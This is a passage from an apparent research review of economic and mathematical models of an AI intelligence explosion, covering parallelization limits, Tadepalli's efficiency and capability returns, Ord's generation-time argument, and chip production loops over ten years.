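Even unlimited computing power would not allow every step of research to happen at the same time. Trammell argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the "parallelization technology" that lets researchers work in parallel. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example of this technology. This limit differs from the problem that σ measures, because a company could have plenty of labour and computing power and still be unable to use them all at once.

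AI research has two such limits. The first is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. The second is coordination. AI systems can share code and records instantly, which helps, but copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

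Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual models of an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the explosion happens more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration. Pour's claim could be true even in the last case, since steady growth of about 60% a year is enough. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still cause a technological explosion, but that the usual evidence cannot show when.

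There is little direct evidence on how well automated researchers work in parallel. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a test in which three automated laboratories worked at the same time and produced 40 papers each. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did, but they duplicated some of each other's work and cost about $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. The result fits Trammell's argument, though a test of three laboratories is weak evidence of how a million researchers would perform.

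Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. To estimate σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest extending the experiment Ho and Whitfill propose by randomly varying labour as well as computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone would barely help but doubling both would help a lot, the inputs are strong complements.

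### What a shortage would mean over ten years

Suppose β is 1, so that constant research effort improves software by the same absolute amount each month, and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months at today's pace. If σ were 0 and the number of useful experiments stayed fixed, automated researchers would not speed this up, but software would still improve about 28-fold in ten years.

A hundredfold improvement in software would require research to be 3.7 times as fast. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in research labour would be just enough if σ were 0.7, but no amount of labour would be enough if σ were 0.5. A fairly strong bottleneck could therefore prevent endless acceleration and still allow a hundredfold improvement.

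Over ten years, companies would also buy more chips. If their largest training runs grew as fast as their computing power, they could not run any more near-frontier experiments, so the extra chips would not speed up research. But the chips could still run more AI workers. The following table combines the worst case for research, a 28-fold improvement in software, with different rates of growth in computing power. It starts from 20 million AI workers and assumes that their running costs fall in proportion to software improvements. The number of AI workers would have to grow about 40,000-fold to meet Pour's threshold if everyone in the world counts, or 150-fold if only researchers count.

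| Yearly growth in computing power | Growth in AI workers over ten years | Threshold met, counting everyone? | Threshold met, counting only researchers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28-fold | No | No |
| 2-fold | 28,000-fold | No | Yes |
| 2.5-fold | 264,000-fold | Yes | Yes |

The margin in the last row is smaller than it looks. One calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* implies that running costs fall only with the square root of training efficiency. If so, the number of AI workers would grow about 50,000-fold, which is barely enough when everyone is counted.

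The supply of chips could depend on AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which leads to better AI. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model such loops across the economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to singular growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. But these loops are limited by how quickly companies can build factories and power stations, so if computing power for experiments runs short, reaching the hundredfold threshold would depend much more on the pace of construction.

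## Tadepalli: efficiency and capability must both keep pace

Most models of an explosion add up all research labour into a single quantity. They therefore imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, considers this implausible. Adding up labour this way also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system could replace a strong one.

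In his October 2026 paper, Tadepalli considers what happens if AI cannot do some research tasks, however many copies a company runs. A software explosion would then have to meet two conditions, and far exceeding one would not make up for missing the other.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is also sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel could make AI dramatically more capable. Trammell points out that automation could improve the quality of research as well as the quantity. Each copy could develop better judgement about what to study, and companies could eventually make their AI researchers more varied in how they think than a human team.

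### From one quantity to a range of tasks

Tadepalli divides AI research into a continuous range of tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do a share α, which he calls capability. Efficiency, ν, is the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A company with *Z* units of inference compute has AI labour equivalent to *X* = ν*Z* human researchers. Tadepalli holds both *Z* and the number of human researchers, *L*, fixed.

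In Tadepalli's definition, capability rises only when AI can do something it could not do before. If a model that can already write code starts to write better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency, although most people would call the model more capable.

Research needs every task, and extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. How far it does so depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which lies between 0 and 1. Even if the company divides its people and chips in the best possible way, its research effort cannot exceed either of two limits:

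- *L* + *X*, the total supply of human and AI labour
- *L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), the most that the company could achieve with unlimited AI labour while people did the remaining tasks

With a σ of 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, his formula gives the following research effort, as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone:

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
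|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to human labour | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times human labour | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 10,000 times human labour | 5.9 | 315 | 7,800 |

In the top row, greater capability does not increase research effort, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. In the first column, AI labour grows 10,000-fold but research effort less than triples, because people still have to do half of the tasks.

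### Why both returns have to exceed 1

Technology, *A*, improves according to the same kind of equation that Eth and Davidson use, with research effort *R* in place of labour:

Growth rate of *A* = δ*R*^λ*A*^(−β)

Tadepalli then assumes that efficiency rises in proportion to *A*^η, and that the share of tasks only people can do falls in proportion to *A*^(−μ). As technology advances, the total supply of labour eventually grows like *A*^η, while the limit set by the human-only tasks grows like *A*^(μ/(1−σ)). In the long run, research effort grows at the slower of these two rates.

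If efficiency is slower, the growth rate of technology is proportional to *A*^(λη−β), which rises only if λη is greater than β. If capability is slower, the exponent is λμ/(1−σ) − β, and this has to be positive instead. Dividing by β turns the two conditions into two returns:

- Efficiency return = λη/β
- Capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Progress keeps accelerating only if the capability return and the efficiency return both exceed 1. If the capability return is too low, AI labour becomes abundant but the tasks left to people limit overall progress, which economists call a Baumol effect. If the efficiency return is too low, AI can do more and more tasks but has too little labour to do them with, because the number of chips is fixed and the population of automated researchers can grow only through efficiency gains.

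Neither condition requires full automation. The human-only share in this model never reaches zero, and what matters is how fast it shrinks. As with Eth and Davidson's *r*, researchers can estimate each return from past growth rates:

- Efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort
- Capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1−σ) × growth of research effort)

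### Efficiency is barely fast enough

Tadepalli measures growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 0.86 log points. He estimates that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 log points. The efficiency return is 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort thus makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

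The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates:

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain | Log points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open language models | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Computation needed to train language models | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Computation needed to train image recognition models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.09 | 1/6 |

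In the first, *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate the gains from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which reduces the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. It is the only one of the four that measures the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have. But it covers few models and less than two years.

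The result depends heavily on the weights. The first estimate alone would give a return of 1.36, and the last alone would give 0.1. Leaving out only the last would raise the return to about 1.26.

Other estimates differ even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds gains of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held constant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training efficiency, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability might fall 60-fold a year. Divided by the same growth in research staff, these figures give returns of about 0.5, 2.7 and 4.8. The estimates do not all measure the same thing, and none directly measures the cost of running AI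 researchers.

Some of the measured gains may also depend on ever larger training runs, which would not be possible in an explosion on fixed chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to inflate the measurements only slightly, because he thinks companies compare each model with a recent predecessor. In his invented example, a new model uses three times as much computing power as the last one, and the old algorithms would need 3.3 times the new model's computing power to match it. At the older model's smaller scale, the gain from the new algorithms would be 2.5-fold.

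That correction is modest, but a return of 1.07 leaves little room for it. Reducing the return in the same proportion would give about 0.8. Tadepalli has already made part of this correction, since one of his four estimates excludes gains that depend on scale.

### Time horizons as evidence of automation

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has released only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer.

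He also needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. He assumes that beyond four hours, the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than *h* falls in proportion to *h*^(−*k*), a pattern called a Pareto tail. He estimates *k* at 1.31 from tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or about 60%, of the work that remains.

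Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, which is 1.93 log points a year. The 50% success rate in its definition makes little difference here, because the 80% time horizon has grown equally fast. Tadepalli attributes about 46% of the growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which he excludes because chips are fixed. The capability return is then:

(1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

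This estimate rests on thin evidence about long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. If the tail starts at one hour instead of four, *k* falls to 0.52 and the return to about 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of σ. Setting it to 0, so that no task can make up for another, reduces the return to about 1.3. Either change alone leaves the return above 1, but together they reduce it to about 0.5.

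A more basic problem is that some short tasks are hard to automate. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring. They average 3.2 on its 16-point scale of messiness, and none scores above 8. Choosing a promising research direction might take an expert only an afternoon, yet this kind of judgement is much of what separates someone like Radford from a first-year student. The time horizon could reach several months without AI becoming good at such judgement.

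Direct reports of automation suggest slower progress than the time horizon does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The remaining share therefore fell from 99% to 74%, or about 0.7 log points a year, compared with the roughly 2.5 that the time horizon implies. Using Anthropic's figures in the formula lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.95.

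Two figures from one company do not establish a trend, and the pace could pick up as AI moves beyond the first tasks. The figures also leave out work that AI does under closer supervision. Even so, the capability condition is less certain to hold than one would expect from a return of 3.45.

### Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs from ranges based on published estimates. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency return and 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability return, so either could fall below 1.

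| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that 49% is the share of draws from his chosen distributions that produce an explosion, not the probability of one. Different reasonable choices of distribution would change it. For example, his range for efficiency growth, about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, excludes Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. He also thinks the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability, even if the model is right.

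He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since its return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. Both conditions hold in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. The ranking of the two returns depends on using the time horizon, however, and with Anthropic's figures for automation, capability would narrowly be the bottleneck instead.

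Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable result for the present. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive. Over those 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high.

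The two results are compatible, because Tadepalli's returns describe the long run, when AI does most of the research. The gain per point is probably rising as AI takes on more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff, so if AI has started to supply much of it, total effort has grown faster than his figure of 0.86 and both returns are lower than he estimates.

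### Where the model could fail

The formulas assume that a 1% improvement in technology always has a fixed percentage effect on each of efficiency and the human-only share. Cunningham and colleagues explain why gains could instead come in a temporary "growth spurt". If training a model involves two equally costly processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. A hundredfold gain would require the other process to make up no more than 1% of the original cost.

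Another simplification is that AI is equally efficient at every task it can do. In practice, the newest abilities tend to be expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed level of performance became cheaper, but the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and did more reasoning. If newly automated research tasks need the most expensive models, the number of automated researchers could grow much more slowly than expected from the efficiency figures.

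The problem of the first-year students also arises within a single task, because Tadepalli still treats better work and cheaper work as interchangeable. If AI became much better than any human at choosing research directions, this would count only as higher efficiency in the model. The model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, which could make its conclusions too pessimistic.

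The model could be too optimistic about computing power because it includes only the chips that run AI researchers. It omits those used for training runs and experiments, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration even if both returns were well above 1.

### What a hundredfold increase requires

Research can keep accelerating indefinitely only if both limits on research effort keep rising quickly. To reach 100 times the research effort people achieve alone, the limits only have to rise far enough. AI labour must be at least 99 times human labour, and AI must be able to do at least 83% of research tasks if σ is 0.61, or 99% if σ is 0. If the share of tasks only humans can do kept shrinking at the rate in Anthropic's figures, the share AI can do would rise from 26% to 83% in about two years and to 99% in about six.

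Pour's claim begins later, once superintelligence exists. If superintelligence exceeds people at all useful tasks, no human-only tasks remain and only the efficiency condition matters. That condition holds in 56% of Tadepalli's draws. But Pour's definition also allows AI that is better than people at most tasks, and the tasks left to people could then still limit research. If people had to do a tenth of the research, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort about 370-fold if σ is 0.61, but only tenfold if σ is 0.

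As in Eth and Davidson's model, the efficiency return does not have to exceed 1 for a hundredfold gain within ten years. At exactly 1, with efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year, the same chips can run 100 times as many AI workers after five years. If growth starts at this pace but the return is 0.8, a hundredfold gain takes a little over nine years, assuming researchers do not duplicate each other's work. At 0.7 it takes about 16 years. At the lower end of Tadepalli's interval, a hundredfold gain would therefore take more than ten years if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

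More chips would make up for much of this. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and efficiency only 1.6-fold, as Gundlach estimates, the number of AI workers would grow fourfold a year. Starting from 20 million, it would grow 40,000-fold in less than eight years, enough to meet Pour's threshold even if the threshold is based on the whole world's population.

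## Ord: how long each round of improvement takes

Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed would have doubled infinitely many times. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff.

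A hundredfold increase within ten years needs very little of this acceleration. If the first doubling of speed took two years and each later one took a year, seven doublings would take eight years and produce a 128-fold increase. Without any acceleration, speed would increase only 32-fold in ten years.

Solomonoff's own version includes money as well as speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve twice as fast if the research community doubled in size. His equations are:

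d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

Here *c* is the size of the partly artificial community of computer scientists, *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* is spending. At the starting price, a year of spending at *R* = 1 would buy AI equal to the whole human community. The community becomes infinite after 4.6 years if *R* is 1, about 11 years if *R* is 0.1, and about 21.5 years if *R* is 0.01.

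Solomonoff used the middle figure for his forecast. He did not take the infinity literally, but thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. This is close to Pour's claim 38 years later. But the forecast depends heavily on spending. In these equations the hundredfold increase comes only about six weeks before the infinity, so spending a tenth as much would delay it by roughly a decade.

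In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. He considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. He found that computing power still reaches infinity if it grows with the square of knowledge, but grows only exponentially if it is proportional to knowledge.

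### Three kinds of growth

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary between these outcomes. Toby Ord explores the same boundary in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where *A* stands for some measure of AI's abilities. In all the equations below, *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at the same rate (*k* = 0.46 a year), which is just enough for steady growth to reach a hundredfold in ten years.

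| Type of growth | Equation | Time to a hundredfold | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | d*A*/d*t* = *kA* | 10 years | never |
| Super-exponential but not singular | d*A*/d*t* = *kA*(1 + ln *A*) | 3.7 years | never |
| Singular | d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^1.1 | 8 years | 22 years |

With any exponent above 1, *A* reaches infinity in a finite time. The exponent in Eth and Davidson's model is 1 + λ − β, so *r* above 1 always gives this singular growth. In the middle equation, the percentage growth rate also keeps rising, but *A* stays finite forever. *A* still reaches a hundredfold increase more than four years earlier in the middle equation than in the singular one.

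Ord gives an example of how the middle kind could arise. If researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, total progress would roughly follow this pattern. He accepts that the middle kind is a narrow special case in continuous equations like these, and that a small amount of duplicated work could rule it out. It becomes far more likely once the equations allow for the time each improvement takes.

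### Why the rounds have to get shorter

Continuous equations assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, AI improves in rounds, because a company has to find a better method, use it to build a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. These steps are short enough to ignore, but a round of AI improvement could take months or years.

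If every round of improvement takes the same amount of time, *A* cannot become infinite by any given date, because only a finite number of rounds fit before then and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that each round raises *A* by *A*². The continuous equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², starting from 1, reaches infinity in the time of a single round. In separate rounds, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, so with six-month rounds it passes a hundredfold increase after two years.

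Ord's theorem states exactly when such a process is singular. Both of these conditions must hold:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- **The boundlessness condition:** *A* passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

If the generation times have a finite total and *A* has no upper bound, all the rounds finish by a certain date and *A* passes every finite level before then. Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times don't shrink fast enough to have a finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so *A* is still finite then, however large the gain from each round. If *A* has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that bound.

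The conditions are sharp, but they have little to do with the hundredfold threshold. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the Zeno condition, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no finite total. Growth therefore cannot be singular, yet more than 12,000 rounds fit into ten years, and a gain of 0.04% in each would be enough for a hundredfold increase.

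Singular growth can also be too slow to produce a hundredfold increase within ten years. In one of Ord's examples, the *n*th round adds 1/*n* to *A*, and the generation time shrinks as 1/*n*^1.01, very slightly faster than 1/*n*. This growth is singular, but if the first round takes a year and *A* starts at 1, *A* reaches 100 only after about 63 years and infinity after about 101. Singular growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Pour's claim.

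Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a version of Chan and colleagues' model in which each improvement in software enlarges the research workforce only after a fixed delay. Any delay, however short, prevents software quality from reaching infinity in a finite time. Growth is still super-exponential when *r* is above 1. If the delay is three months and *r* is 1.39, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every six months. In a numerical solution of their equation with Chan and colleagues' values, a three-month delay extends the time to a hundredfold improvement from 16 months to about 29.

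### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He considers the following sequence quite plausible:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research. Rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. AI does all the research, but the rounds cannot get any shorter. Growth settles into a new exponential, much faster than the old one.
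4. AI approaches some ceiling, and growth levels off.

Superintelligence would probably arrive late in the second phase or during the third. Most of a hundredfold increase could then happen at a high but steady rate, before the plateau.

The third phase depends on each round raising *A* by the same percentage, which Ord does not try to establish. If each round added the same absolute amount, growth would be linear. Diminishing returns could also make the gains smaller each time. Suppose rounds take six months, the first brings a 50% gain, and each later percentage gain is a tenth smaller than the last. After ten years *A* has grown only about 48-fold, and it never reaches a hundredfold. A short generation time therefore helps only if researchers keep finding worthwhile improvements.

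### How much each round has to bring

If each round raises intelligence by the same percentage, as in Chalmers's argument, the percentage needed for a hundredfold increase in ten years depends only on how long a round takes. If rounds take six months, there are 20 in ten years, and each must raise intelligence by about 26%, because 1.26²⁰ is slightly more than 100.

| Generation time | Rounds in ten years | Gain needed in each round |
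|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 151% |
| 1 year | 10 | 58% |
| 6 months | 20 | 26% |
| 3 months | 40 | 12% |
| 1 month | 120 | 4% |

Small differences in the gain per round matter over so many rounds. With six-month rounds, a gain of 30% passes the threshold after 18 rounds, or nine years, while a gain of 20% takes 26 rounds, or 13 years. With three-month rounds, a gain of 15% takes a little over eight years, and a gain of 10% takes more than twelve.

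Recent efficiency gains mostly exceed these requirements. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes 2.5 times as efficient each year, which is a gain of 58% every six months. Gundlach's lower estimate of 1.6 times a year is a gain of 26% every six months, which leaves almost no margin. If everyone in the world is counted, AI labour must grow 40,000-fold, which would require a gain of 70% in each six-month round or 30% in each three-month round.

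These figures leave out new chips, which let a company run more copies of its current model even while a long training run delays the next one.

### Which steps set the minimum?

AI can improve through several loops that run at very different speeds. According to Ord, it could take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technology that prints the finest features on chips. Better initial training takes months. An AI system might take seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and organises its work. But he expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same.

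Training is the most obvious bottleneck for software improvement. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a leading model takes about three months to train. Epoch AI found that training runs of notable models had lengthened by about 20% a year since 2010, so developers had been using longer runs to build better models instead of trying to shorten each round.

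If an algorithm makes training twice as efficient, a company can use the gain to train an equally capable model in about half the time, but that gain then doesn't make the model any better. In Forethought's central case, software has to double about five times before research becomes twice as fast. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the whole cycle becomes twice as fast after about six. This works only if companies can divide the training among enough chips.

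Retraining causes a longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought modelled this case with software that initially doubles about every month, which is roughly ten times today's pace. The table gives the number of months until software reaches infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
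|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The model retrains AI continuously instead of in rounds, so it can still reach infinity, which Ord's minimum generation time would prevent. It also assumes that progress accelerates. Given that assumption, long training runs delay the explosion by months, not decades. They are a good reason to doubt that the explosion could happen in a few weeks, but a much weaker objection to a hundredfold increase in ten years.

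Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining. Forethought suggests that large gains from these could allow very rapid progress, but Ord is more doubtful about how much a model can improve without retraining. The disagreement matters less over ten years, because a company could use these improvements between training runs rather than rely on them alone.

Testing could also set a minimum length for each round. If a company spent three months testing each new model after three months of training, each round would take six months instead of three, and the gain needed per round to reach a hundredfold increase in ten years would rise from 12% to 26%. Ord also mentions deliberate limits, such as enforced pauses when AI reaches certain levels of ability or a cap on monthly improvement. A strict enough cap would prevent a hundredfold increase even if it were technically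 possible.

### Could anyone tell that an explosion had begun?

Rising growth rates do not show that growth is singular. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would never reach infinity, but it would grow more than a hundredfold in less than a year.

His objection applies to any measurement over a limited range. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens at every later level of ability, so a slowdown now could precede an acceleration, or the reverse. Measured returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion, but they are not conclusive without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Measurements of AI progress are also noisy, and near the borderline a tiny difference changes the long-run result.

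Pour's claim is easier to test because it concerns a finite increase. If cumulative intelligence had already grown tenfold after superintelligence arrived, observers would have to extrapolate the trend over only one more tenfold increase.

Li and colleagues calculate how soon an ideal observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. In their model, improvements of equal size arrive at random times. If progress is accelerating, they arrive more and more often as the software gets better. The observer sees every improvement and knows the initial pace and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer has to decide which pattern is real, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

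With Chan and colleagues' values, the answer depends on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones:

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Total gain by then | Average time left before infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months |
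| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 8 days |

The observer can detect the acceleration long before a hundredfold gain if progress consists of many small improvements, but if each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the hundredfold gain has already happened by the time of the decision.

When the acceleration is gradual, the observer needs about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements to detect it, where ℓ is the amount each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. An acceleration one-eighth as strong therefore takes four times as many improvements to detect. The increase is less than eightfold because the difference between the two patterns grows as the record gets longer.

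Real observers would need more time. They see papers, experiments and new models without knowing which ones contain a lasting improvement. They also do not know the exact initial pace. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that this second uncertainty would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. If each improvement were 10%, software would then be nearly 100 times as good by the time observers decided.

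Even someone who knew every parameter could not predict the date precisely. If each improvement doubles software quality, Li and colleagues' model reaches infinity after 19 months on average, with a 90% range from about 10 to 32 months. Uncertainty about *r* widens the range. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution based on one of the published intervals for *r*. When *r* exceeds 1, the median time to infinity is about 17 months, but 7% of cases take more than ten years. In those slow cases, growth is close to exponential at first, and software still improves a hundredfold in about two and a half years.

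Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. These figures could show whether the rounds are getting shorter and whether they are approaching a minimum length, which a rising capability score alone would not show.

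## Chips, data and physical limits over a ten-year span

Models of a software intelligence explosion usually hold the supply of chips fixed. This is a reasonable simplification over a few months, which is too short to build many chip factories, power stations or data centres, but companies can build a great many in ten years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, cite an estimate by Epoch AI that the world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. At this rate it would grow a hundredfold in less than four years and about 145,000-fold in ten.

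The growth in computing investment could also fail to last ten years. Investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and another decade at that rate would multiply it about 9,500-fold. If OpenAI's spending on computing power grew this fast from its mid-2025 level of $13 billion a year, it would reach about $124 trillion a year after a decade, roughly the output of the whole world economy today. Either investment slows well before then, or AI makes the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

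### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms, training data and tools. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, which manufactures chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, so the same number of factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run more factories.

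| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to print the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. They use Nvidia's revenue to estimate how long it takes to produce new chips. If sales double every 12 months, it takes about a year to produce as many chips as already exist. An improved chip design therefore spreads slowly, even if AI can invent it within hours.

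The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because it depends least on new discoveries. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, as long as raw materials last, and any improvement in the robots would increase output further. Chip research has also had unusually high returns. Historically, each doubling of research inputs, which include equipment as well as researchers, led to about five doublings of computing power per dollar.

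AI could quickly supply the extra researchers needed to sustain Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could use AI to match the 18-fold increase in researchers since the 1970s in little more than a year, at the same cost. They add that the AI researchers would still have to wait for physical experiments.

Long construction times limit how many times chip production can be scaled up in a decade. If a chip factory takes three years to build, ten years allows three successive rounds of construction, and each would have to multiply production 4.6-fold to achieve a hundredfold increase, which would be very hard for the building industry. These delays might shrink as AI improves, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill note that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in about a day. This suggests that physics allows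 much faster production than today's factories achieve, but it is weak evidence about what companies could build in the next ten years.

One loop can also sustain growth when another slows. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly but slows after a thousandfold gain, and chips later drive more gradual growth. If running costs fell in proportion to the software gain, there would be 1,000 times as many AI workers. This is enough for Pour's threshold if only researchers count and AI starts with 20 million workers. If everyone in the world counts, AI labour has to grow about 40,000-fold, so computing power would also have to grow 40-fold, or about 45% a year over ten years.

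### How much growth in computing power is enough?

If inference compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, far below the recent rate, it would still rise about 14-fold in ten years. Software would then have to become only about seven times as efficient to allow 100 times as many AI workers. That requires an improvement of 22% a year, which is modest compared with any recent estimate.

The requirement is higher for the world total. The right-hand column below again assumes 20 million AI workers at the start and counts everyone in the world:

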